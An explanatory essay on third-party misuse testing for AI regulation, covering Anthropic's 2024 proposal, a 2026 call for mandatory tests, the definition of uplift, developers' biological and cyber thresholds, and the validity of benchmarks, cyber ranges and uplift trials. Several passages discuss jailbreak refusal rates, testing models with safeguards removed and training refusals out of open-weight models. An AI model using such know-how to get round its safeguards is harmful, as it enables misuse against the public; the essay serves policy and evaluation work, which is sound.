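# Misuse tests and independent testers as building blocks of AI regulation

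## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Third-party misuse testing is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence. Before a company releases a powerful AI model, an outside body would measure how much the model could help someone do serious harm, and the result would affect whether and how the company may release it. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, set out the idea in a policy post in March 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law to make such tests compulsory.

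Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster having a chatbot write scam letters and a terrorist group using one to plan a biological attack. The term excludes accidents, such as a model giving a nurse the wrong drug dose, and harm that a system causes on its own without anyone intending it. A model's misuse potential is how much it could add to the harm that malicious people can already do with search engines, textbooks and accomplices. A misuse test is a fixed procedure for gathering evidence about this potential. For example, testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Developers try to prevent misuse of capable models with safeguards, which include refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access.

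### A law that depends on a test

Car crash tests show how a law can depend on a test. In the United States, a company may not sell a new car unless it meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, more than sixty of them. NHTSA (2020) explains in a notice on its test procedures that the standard for occupant protection sets maximum readings on certain injury measures, such as how far the chest is compressed, for a dummy in a crash of up to 35 miles per hour. Further text describes how the agency prepares the car and takes the readings.

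In a frontal crash test that NHTSA reported, at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), the two dummies scored 138.4 and 120.8 on the head injury criterion, against a threshold of 700. Engineers compute this criterion from how hard and for how long the head decelerates. The test was part of the agency's consumer rating programme, not a legal compliance test, but compliance tests also compare a reading with a limit. In a regulation, a threshold is the level of measured capability or risk at which a rule requires something to happen.

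Lawmakers care about deaths and injuries, but the agency measures a crash-test dummy, so the law works only as well as the dummy's readings track human injuries. If the dummy's chest behaves unlike a human chest, the agency will clear some cars that kill their drivers (false negatives) and fail some that would have protected them (false positives). A test can also be accurate but leave out something that matters. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. If a standard covers only the cord and ignores the heating element, a buyer cannot use it to judge whether the pot is electrically safe.

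The test procedure has to be fixed as well as suitable, because a manufacturer that faces penalties needs to know in advance what will count as a failure. Federal law requires car safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and NHTSA takes this to mean that different laboratories should get the same results, using instruments rather than opinion.

The car is an imperfect model for AI in one respect, because American car law relies on a test but does not require an outsider to run it before the car goes on sale. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own, and they may rely on simulations or engineering analysis if they exercise reasonable care. The agency then buys certified cars and crashes some of them.

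### Who tests, and what the tester hands over

Specialists in product standards sort testers by their interest in the product. In NIST's terms, the first party is usually the maker, the second is usually the purchaser or user, and the third is an independent body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) specifies that a third-party laboratory has no interest in the organisation that supplies the product or in using the product.

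With AI models, the first party is the developer and the second party is a customer, such as a bank that tests a model on its own paperwork before signing a contract. The bank will learn whether the model suits its needs, but it has little reason to find out whether a stranger could use it to attack a hospital's computers. Most victims of misuse neither made nor bought the model, so customers' testing does little for them, and the argument is mainly about developers and third parties.

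Developers' own testing has advantages. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published *Independent Evaluations* (2024) two days after Anthropic's post appeared. It says that internal assessments were more mature than independent ones at the time, and that they benefit from access to material inside the company. The agency also warned that pressure to open internal assessments to outside scrutiny might make companies examine themselves less rigorously. It still judged self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient", because entities that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

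Other industries differ on whether makers can certify their own products or must use an independent tester. Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators generally accept a maker's own declaration where a failure would do little damage, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. ANSI lists high risk from non-compliance as one reason to use a third party. Risk is not the only factor, though, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while makers of children's products must send them to an independent laboratory.

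Tests, audits and certificates also differ. Carnahan and Phelps take their definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000. A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a specified procedure. Its finding does not include a statement that the thing is acceptable. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other facts to determine how far somebody has met specified requirements. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that the thing meets specified requirements. Makers and buyers can both run tests, and a maker can issue a declaration about its own product, but neither can certify it under ANSI's table of who may do what.

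Suppose an outside group gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and reports that the model completed forty. The group has tested the model. If it reads the developer's logs to check that the developer ran its own tests as claimed, it has audited the developer. It has certified the model only if it signs a statement that the model falls below a legal threshold. Somebody has to set a requirement before forty out of a hundred can count as a pass or a failure. Even a certificate has no legal force of its own, so a legislature has to supply the consequence. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the 2020 edition of the standard, includes the standard's caution that such assurance provides no contractual or legal guarantee.

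Testers can themselves be accredited, which means that a body inspects them and formally recognises them as competent and impartial. The US workplace safety agency, for example, recognises private laboratories that meet international standards and its own additional rules, and it audits them afterwards.

### Anthropic's post of March 2024

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) names two ingredients of a workable regime. The first is effective and broadly trusted tests of how an AI system behaves and how people might misuse it. The second is trusted and legitimate third parties, who would run these tests and audit the companies' own testing.

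The proposal covers more than misuse. Anthropic also wanted oversight of discrimination, election integrity and accidents caused by a system's autonomous behaviour. It singled out national security as an area where outside testing already seemed helpful, giving as examples capabilities that could meaningfully speed up the making of biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would change how it released a model if a test found such a capability. It might remove the capability from the widely available version or offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked, and it would make sure the relevant government agencies knew.

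The proposal's first reason for outside testing is that the models are general-purpose. Regulators usually work sector by sector, with one set of rules for medical devices and another for aircraft, but developers build a single large model that other firms adapt to a vast number of uses. Each use inherits some of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Testing the model itself therefore covers risks that regulators would otherwise find separately in many sectors, or miss altogether.

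Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to test its models for misuse and accident risks and to deploy only those that pass. It called this kind of testing insufficient because a single private company makes the decisions. It said testing had to be broadly trusted and apply to every developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. It cited food, medicine, cars and aerospace as precedents. Those industries show that governments can impose product tests on everyone in a market, but they are weaker precedents for outside testing, since American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars.

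Anthropic also stated a political motive. It thought a major incident would probably provoke hasty rules that were both stifling and ineffective, and it preferred to help design careful ones beforehand. It wanted as little regulation as would do the job, because rules are hard to remove once passed. The regime would cover only the largest and most computationally intensive systems, and the law would require only a few tests. Testing would have two stages, with a quick automated screen before any closer examination. Anthropic thought that tests that were easy to run but inaccurate would achieve nothing, while accurate tests that were hard to run would favour companies with more money.

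It expected many kinds of tester:

- Private companies would build and run tests under contract, as the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had done for Anthropic. They might also run tests that the law requires, much as accounting firms audit other companies' books.
- Universities might run testing programmes of their own, some of them under government supervision.
- Government agencies would carry out a small number of tests themselves, above all on national security, where part of the relevant knowledge is classified.

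Anthropic did not claim to know how these bodies would fit together. It proposed practice runs and experiments to find out.

The post also discusses open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run and alter the model. Anthropic thought that most open models, perhaps all of them, were safe to publish at the time, but that this might change. It acknowledged that it "is not an impartial actor here", since it mainly sells access to models whose weights it keeps to itself, and that it lacked the legitimacy to say what open developers may release. It gave this as a further reason to involve third parties, arguing that somebody without that stake should define a narrow set of serious misuses and apply the same tests to open and closed models.

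Anthropic admitted its interest only in relation to open models. Its interest is broader, because it would be subject to the tests it was asking for, and a well-funded company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival. Anthropic discussed that worry in the post as regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit a powerful company. It argued that testing capacity outside the large companies would make capture less likely.

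### Five premises

Anthropic did not lay out its argument in numbered steps. Applied to misuse, it needs five claims to hold.

1. Some misuse is too severe to regulate only after harm. A court can order compensation for the victims of a fraud. It can do little for the victims of a deliberate epidemic, whose losses could exceed everything the developer owns. For lesser misuse, liability after the event may serve well enough.
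2. Testers can measure a model's contribution to that misuse before release. Car engineers can wreck a real car. Nobody can stage a real biological attack to see whether a model helped, so testers must measure something safer and argue from that to the danger.
3. The developer's own measurement is not enough. This need not mean that developers cheat. The company that stands to lose money from a bad result also chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and writes up the findings.
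4. An outsider can measure it as well or better. This does not follow from the third premise. The developer has full access to the model and employs the people who built it, and a tester can be perfectly impartial and still do worse work.
5. The result can justify a proportionate decision. A decision is proportionate if its burden matches the danger that the test has shown. Closer checks on customers call for less certainty than a ban on release.

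How much the proposal suffers from a false premise depends on which one it is. If the second is false, the tester's independence hardly matters, because the test itself is meaningless. If only the fourth is false, lawmakers could fall back on something like the arrangement for cars, in which makers test their own products under threat of penalties and a regulator checks a sample. If the fifth is false, test results could still inform the public and scientists, but could not determine whether a model goes on sale. Anthropic lobbied for roughly this use of test results in 2025.

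### From transparency to mandatory tests

Anthropic backed transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and to report serious safety incidents. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why the company had asked for no more than this. In 2023 and 2024 it expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Rules written that early might have missed the real dangers. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, Amodei wrote that when requirements are fixed in a list, the ones that matter very little can easily end up consuming 95% of the compliance effort. That problem is much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's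 policy.

By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view had shown how serious a risk frontier models pose to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow. He wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a set level of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Of these, cyber and biological attacks are the clear cases of misuse.

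He also wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a release based on such tests, within those four areas and with protection against political favouritism. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. He left open whether a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government should do the testing. Anthropic published a legislative proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. The White House had by then issued an executive order for a programme to test offensive cyber capabilities before release, though LawAI notes that the programme was to be voluntary. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step.

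In 2024 Anthropic already expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before wide deployment, after a period of trial and error. Amodei added urgency and the power to stop a release. He had earlier argued for waiting because the form of the risks and the best way to test for them were both uncertain. He answered the first concern, at least for cyberattacks, but said much less about the second.

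## What misuse potential means

A law of the kind Amodei wants would have testers report how much a model could help an attacker, and "how much" needs a definition. The usual measure is uplift, the change in a person's chance of success when they have the model:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other means)

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's probability of success compared with the best other means. Those means are whatever the attacker would use if the model did not exist, which may include an older AI system. If an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with or without the model, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answers look expert.

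Both probabilities depend on who is attempting what. Calculating them therefore requires a threat model, an account of who would misuse the AI, for what purpose, by what steps and with what resources. The probabilities would both change, usually by different amounts, if the threat model described a team with a laboratory and millions of dollars instead of a biology student working alone.

### Two groups of attackers

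Take an invented case in which 1,000 novices and 20 experts each attempt the same kind of attack, everyone acting alone.

| | 1,000 novices | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.3% | 50% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 3 | 1.25 |
| Difference (uplift) | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Expected successes without the model | 1 | 8 |
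| Expected successes with the model | 3 | 10 |
| Extra successes | 2 | 2 |

The model leads to the same number of extra attacks from each group, but a regulator who looks at the ratios will worry about the novices, and one who looks at the differences will worry about the experts. A rule that flags any model that doubles somebody's chance of success would flag this one only because of the novices, while a rule that flags a gain of five percentage points would flag it only because of the experts.

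Extra successes matter because successful attacks hurt people, but their number depends on there being 1,000 novices and 20 experts, and no test of the model can establish those figures. With 10,000 novices, the novices' extra successes would rise from 2 to 20. The model might also lead people to try who otherwise never would have, and another 500 novices with a 0.3% success rate would add 1.5 successes. An expert's attack might also do a hundred times as much damage as a novice's. So a model has a different uplift for each threat model, and its misuse potential can't be expressed as a single number until somebody has chosen a threat model.

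### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

The example assumes that the model helps everyone as well as it can. In practice, safeguards hold some attackers back, so it helps to keep three quantities apart: the model's capability with its safeguards off, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that remains once they are in place. A rough formula connects them:

extra successes = number of attackers × share who get past the safeguards × uplift with safeguards off

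Suppose safeguards stop 95% of the novices and half of the experts, and everyone the safeguards stop falls back on other means. The novices' extra successes drop from 2 to 0.1, and the experts' from 2 to 1. The model's capability is unchanged, but the experts now account for most of the remaining danger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, separates the quantities in a similar way. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work and assesses the residual risk. To measure capability, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic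 ran its automated biological tests on several versions, including one with the safeguards removed, and reported the highest score on each test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an assessment of its model Astra, shows how easily readers could confuse capability, safeguards and remaining risk. The evidence on capability includes a perfect score on a benchmark that requires a model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evidence on safeguards includes a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI gave no number for the remaining risk, only its judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

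The refusal rate measures one layer of protection against one set of tricks, so the other 8.5% is not the remaining risk. An attacker can try again, and if every attempt were independent, ten attempts would get at least one answer about 59% of the time. But OpenAI also runs classifiers (automated filters) and monitors accounts, which may catch an attacker whom the model itself did not refuse.

### An open model, a free textbook and a two-sided skill

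Once a developer releases an open-weight model, users can train away its refusals and run it without any company-run filter or monitor. Nearly every attacker then gets past the safeguards, so the remaining risk depends almost entirely on the model's capability and on who wants to attack.

Users can also train an open-weight model to do new things, so testing it with its refusals switched off is not enough. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its framework provides for fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, as part of the test. A developer also cannot recall published weights when someone finds a better way to use them. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on what a model may later do, and for an open model that caution applies permanently. Much the same is true of a closed model if someone steals a copy of its weights.

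The definition is harder to apply when the help is already free on the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds nothing for somebody who would have found and understood the textbook. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive in a laboratory and spreading the result. On that view, a model could answer every question in a virology quiz and still provide no uplift.

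Public information is of little use to a novice who does not know what to search for, which of two contradictory pages to believe, or why an experiment has failed. To measure how much a model helps, a tester should therefore compare what people achieve with only the internet to what others achieve with both the internet and the model. Narayanan and Kapoor credited OpenAI with making this comparison in an early study of biological threats. They objected that the study covered only a few hours of looking for information, whereas an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

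Cyber skills raise a different difficulty, because the ability to find a software flaw helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to exploit it. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time before a model appears. Defenders then use the model to repair their systems, after which attackers succeed 15% of the time with the model and 8% without it. The model gives attackers an uplift of 7 percentage points, yet attacks succeed less often than before. If the defenders had been slow, attackers with the model might have succeeded 30% of the time.

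Uplift measures what an attacker gains from having the model, given current defences. Finding out whether a release makes people safer requires comparing the world with the release to the world without it, and the result depends on who gets access first and how fast they install repairs. OpenAI planned Astra's release with this in mind, reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. During evaluations, the model had discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. These steps do not change Astra's capability score, but they may considerably reduce the harm to organisations that install the repairs.

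### How developers word their thresholds

In practice, developers choose the threat models when they write their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's system cards label its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying version 2's cyber thresholds to Astra in September.

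| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
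| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment make a biological threat with no human involved | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and using a novel weapon without one of the few specialists it would otherwise need | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
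| OpenAI High, cyber | Nobody in particular | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody in particular | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks from a broad goal, with no human help | None |

OpenAI's High level for biology is close to the definition of uplift. It specifies a person, a task and a baseline, so the natural test is a trial comparing novices with and without the model. CB-1 describes almost the same person but does not specify a baseline.

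The date of the baseline makes a large difference. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 points over its predecessor, and the threshold is a rise of 0.5 points. If testers compared each model only with the one before it, ten releases would raise the chance by a full point without any of them crossing the threshold. A baseline fixed in 2021 prevents that. But a model can then cross the threshold even though several rivals already offer the same help, and holding it back may prevent very little misuse.

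Both companies treat that problem separately as marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what others already pose. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

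CB-2 instead measures whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. A model could help a team a great deal without doing so. In footnotes, Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and suggests that the specialists number in the hundreds. The weapons it has in mind could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross CB-2. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

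Anthropic had revised the CB-2 wording weeks earlier, on 26 May. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the older version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but a reader could plausibly conclude from the finding on Mythos 5 that the model crossed the older threshold, since a team with more resources than that wording required had gained significant uplift.

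The wording also determines which tests a developer runs. For Opus 5, Anthropic assigned three automated tests on known biological threats to CB-1 and two tests of biological design to CB-2. In one of the design tests, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to work out from laboratory measurements what made certain RNA sequences perform well, and then propose better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic called this comparison with skilled people a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. An uplift trial would compare people who have the model with people who do not, but Anthropic ran none on Opus 5 because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field.

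OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do by itself and do not mention a user, so a tester can check them without recruiting human participants. The only comparison with other means is a general condition in OpenAI's framework that the harm must be one nobody could cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Amodei's essay listed cybersecurity among the four areas in which he wanted compulsory tests. The policy's other two thresholds concern misaligned AI systems and automated research.

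A law could not simply copy any of this wording, because "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably hardened" leave the developer to decide what counts. In the invented example, the model triples a novice's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI would have to decide whether that is "meaningful" assistance. A sensible answer would depend on how many novices there are, since the risk OpenAI wants to prevent is more frequent terror attacks.

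The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote a draft government guide on the subject, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. "Dual-use" here refers to models that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The guide's practices are voluntary, according to the notice that announced the second draft, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no final version after that date, and Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still called the guide a draft in an update of March 2026.

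Abbate and Lekas, commenting for a software trade association, praised the institute's first draft, of July 2024, for its clarity about the difficulties, including the unclear relation between measured capability and potential harm and the problem of profiling malicious actors. In terms of the formula above, the institute recognised that testing a model does not reveal the number or skill of the attackers.

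### The objection from context

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that testing a model can settle questions of misuse at all. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Only the web page or attachment is malicious, and the criminal need not show it to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask about is general biology, so to guarantee that a model never helped one, it would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

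From this they conclude that a model's safety depends on the setting in which people use it, and that defences belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The essay's argument is strong against the idea that refusals can make a capable model safe. It also explains why nobody can calculate remaining risk from a test score. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen's May 2024 reply, agrees with many of the essay's points but maintains that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

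That reply concerns where to put safeguards. A separate defence of capability tests is that they can set an upper limit on how much a model helps an attacker. Suppose testers switch off the safeguards, supply tools as good as any attacker will have, and find that an attacker with the model would succeed at most 2% of the time. If the same attacker would succeed 1% of the time without the model, the uplift is at most one percentage point, however the attacker disguises the requests. The testers do not need to know the context, because hiding one's purpose cannot give a model a skill it lacks. However, the limit may be too low if the testers did not try hard enough, and it may not hold once better tools appear.

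Such a limit is much more useful for some kinds of misuse than for others. Any competent model can write a persuasive email, so a test of email writing will hardly distinguish between models. Far fewer models can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. A low score on a test of that skill is reassuring, and a high score is a reason to examine the safeguards and who will have access.

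Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes", but they want testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that defenders have warning. One of their examples is a model that can automate a complex cyberattack, from gathering information to hiding the traces. They also doubt that developers will look hard for such abilities, because a company that finds one it cannot remove must either hold the model back or admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool. They therefore recommend that third parties lead the testing.

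## Validity: does the score track the danger?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having a third party run misuse tests, which helps only if the tests measure the right thing. A test is valid to the extent that its score tracks what the tester wants to know, which for a misuse test is how much a model could help an attacker.

A test has content validity if its tasks cover the skills that matter. It has predictive validity if people who score higher do better afterwards. A written driving exam could cover every rule of the road and still be a poor guide to who will crash. Experts can judge content validity by reading the questions, but checking predictive validity requires comparing scores with outcomes. Car engineers can do that because people crash every day, but biological attacks are so rare that a tester has almost no outcomes to compare scores with.

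*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It treats a model's capability as a construct, meaning a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Researchers can still check whether several tests of the same skill agree with one another (convergent validity) and whether they can be told apart from tests of other skills (discriminant validity). If five mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model's scores on them should rise and fall together.

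Biology benchmarks may do poorly on the second check. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by a member of METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, mentions that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. A biology benchmark may therefore partly measure a model's general capability. A regulator might not mind, since a more capable model may well be more dangerous, but the score is then weaker evidence of a specifically biological danger than the benchmark's name suggests.

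These problems extend well beyond misuse. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences dealt with validity. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and what it claims to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without robust evidence. It also offers a checklist for benchmark makers.

Misuse testers mostly use four kinds of test: written questions, practical tasks the model does alone, simulated computer networks, and trials with people. The easier tests leave out more of an attacker's work. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives the example of models that score among the top 1% of entrants to a biology olympiad. Sceptics put this result down to facts anyone could have looked up, and a better score on the same exam would not settle that argument.

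### Written questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, was an early test of dangerous knowledge. Its main weakness is that it tests facts, and an attacker needs more than facts. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. According to *AI and biological risk*, a post on forecasting dangerous capabilities, Epoch AI considers WMDP much less informative about real biological risk than the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers tacit knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory.

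SecureBio, an American non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 questions on troubleshooting, the skill of working out why an experiment failed and what to change next time. About three dozen leading experts answered portions of it and averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields.

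These scores show that models can provide a great deal of the knowledge that matters in a virology laboratory. To conclude that this makes them dangerous, one must assume that an attacker would notice what had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a bad answer, obtain the necessary materials, and carry out a good answer. The exam doesn't test the first two steps, because experts wrote the questions and included the relevant details.

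Novices who took the test with help from models scored 28% in a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company, cited by Hindustan Times. They did better than the experts but scored only about half as high as the latest models did alone. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used weaker models, but it suggests that much of a model's knowledge may never reach the person using it.

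The same test can also cover different things depending on who runs it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's result for the text questions only. It counts 279 questions in the full benchmark, 172 of which require images, so Beam's score covers the other 107. Interpreting images of experiments is probably one of the more practical skills tested. The report describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material.

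Benchmarks like this were most useful when models did badly on them. If a model knew much less than a virologist, its developer had some reason to think it could not replace one. METR argues that benchmarks alone can no longer provide this reassurance, because models now outperform experts on most of them.

Misuse tests can still help to compare models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test takers. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer separate one model from another. A harder group of tasks still does, and recent progress has been concentrated in tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. That belief is based on a judgement about the tasks' content, and nobody has yet shown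 that the tasks predict what an attacker could do.

### Practical tasks that the model does alone

A practical task removes some of the assumptions, because the model has to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can use software tools over many steps. In one task, the agents wrote code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. In another, they designed pieces of DNA for assembly in a laboratory. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on every task.

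The researchers also checked some of the results by running scripts written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, on a real liquid-handling robot in three experiments. The robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A successful run is much stronger evidence than a high mark from an automatic grader, because a script can look right and still fail on the machine.

A tester would still have to assume that the attacker has such a robot and suitable materials, and can connect this task to the rest of a plan. The choice of tasks also matters, because these combine biology with programming, which suits a language model unusually well. Success at writing a robot's instructions is weak evidence that a model could help with the stages of an attack that no robot performs.

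OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 used feedback from experiments to improve a procedure for molecular cloning (the copying and joining of DNA) over several rounds of laboratory work. This resembles research more than a single task does, because the model has to interpret results and decide what to try next. But the test measures what a model can contribute in a professional laboratory, and an amateur working alone at home lacks the equipment and has no one to notice mistakes.

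### Simulated networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically than biological ones, because the whole attack takes place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two main types of cyber test. Capture-the-flag challenges require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack, moving from one machine to the next.

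AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. Testers can therefore see how far a model got as well as whether it finished.

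Completing a long attack is much harder than completing each of its steps separately. If a model completed each step 90% of the time and one failure ended the attack, it would finish all 32 steps in only about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in about 52%. The odds are better in real attempts because a model can often go back and try again. Even so, a good score on separate skills may overstate what a model can do in a whole attack, and a small gain in reliability can suddenly make whole attacks possible.

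AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports both kinds of result for the Anthropic model that alarmed Amodei. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

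A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts allow only a rough estimate of either model's success rate.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The attacker starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often use, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

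This matters for OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which refer to hardened targets. A model could finish The Last Ones every time without showing that it could attack a hardened target. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and automatic responses to intruders, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

A failed test can also mislead. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result gave little information about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

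### Trials with people

A trial with people can measure uplift, which none of the tests so far does. The organisers assign participants at random to work with or without the model, so any large difference in success between the two groups is probably due to the model.

The cheaper kind of trial tests only planning. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4 could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It treated a fivefold improvement over the comparison group as the sign of significant risk, and the measured improvement was smaller. *AI and biological risk* reports that Epoch AI found the results confusing, partly because it was unclear where the threshold had come from.

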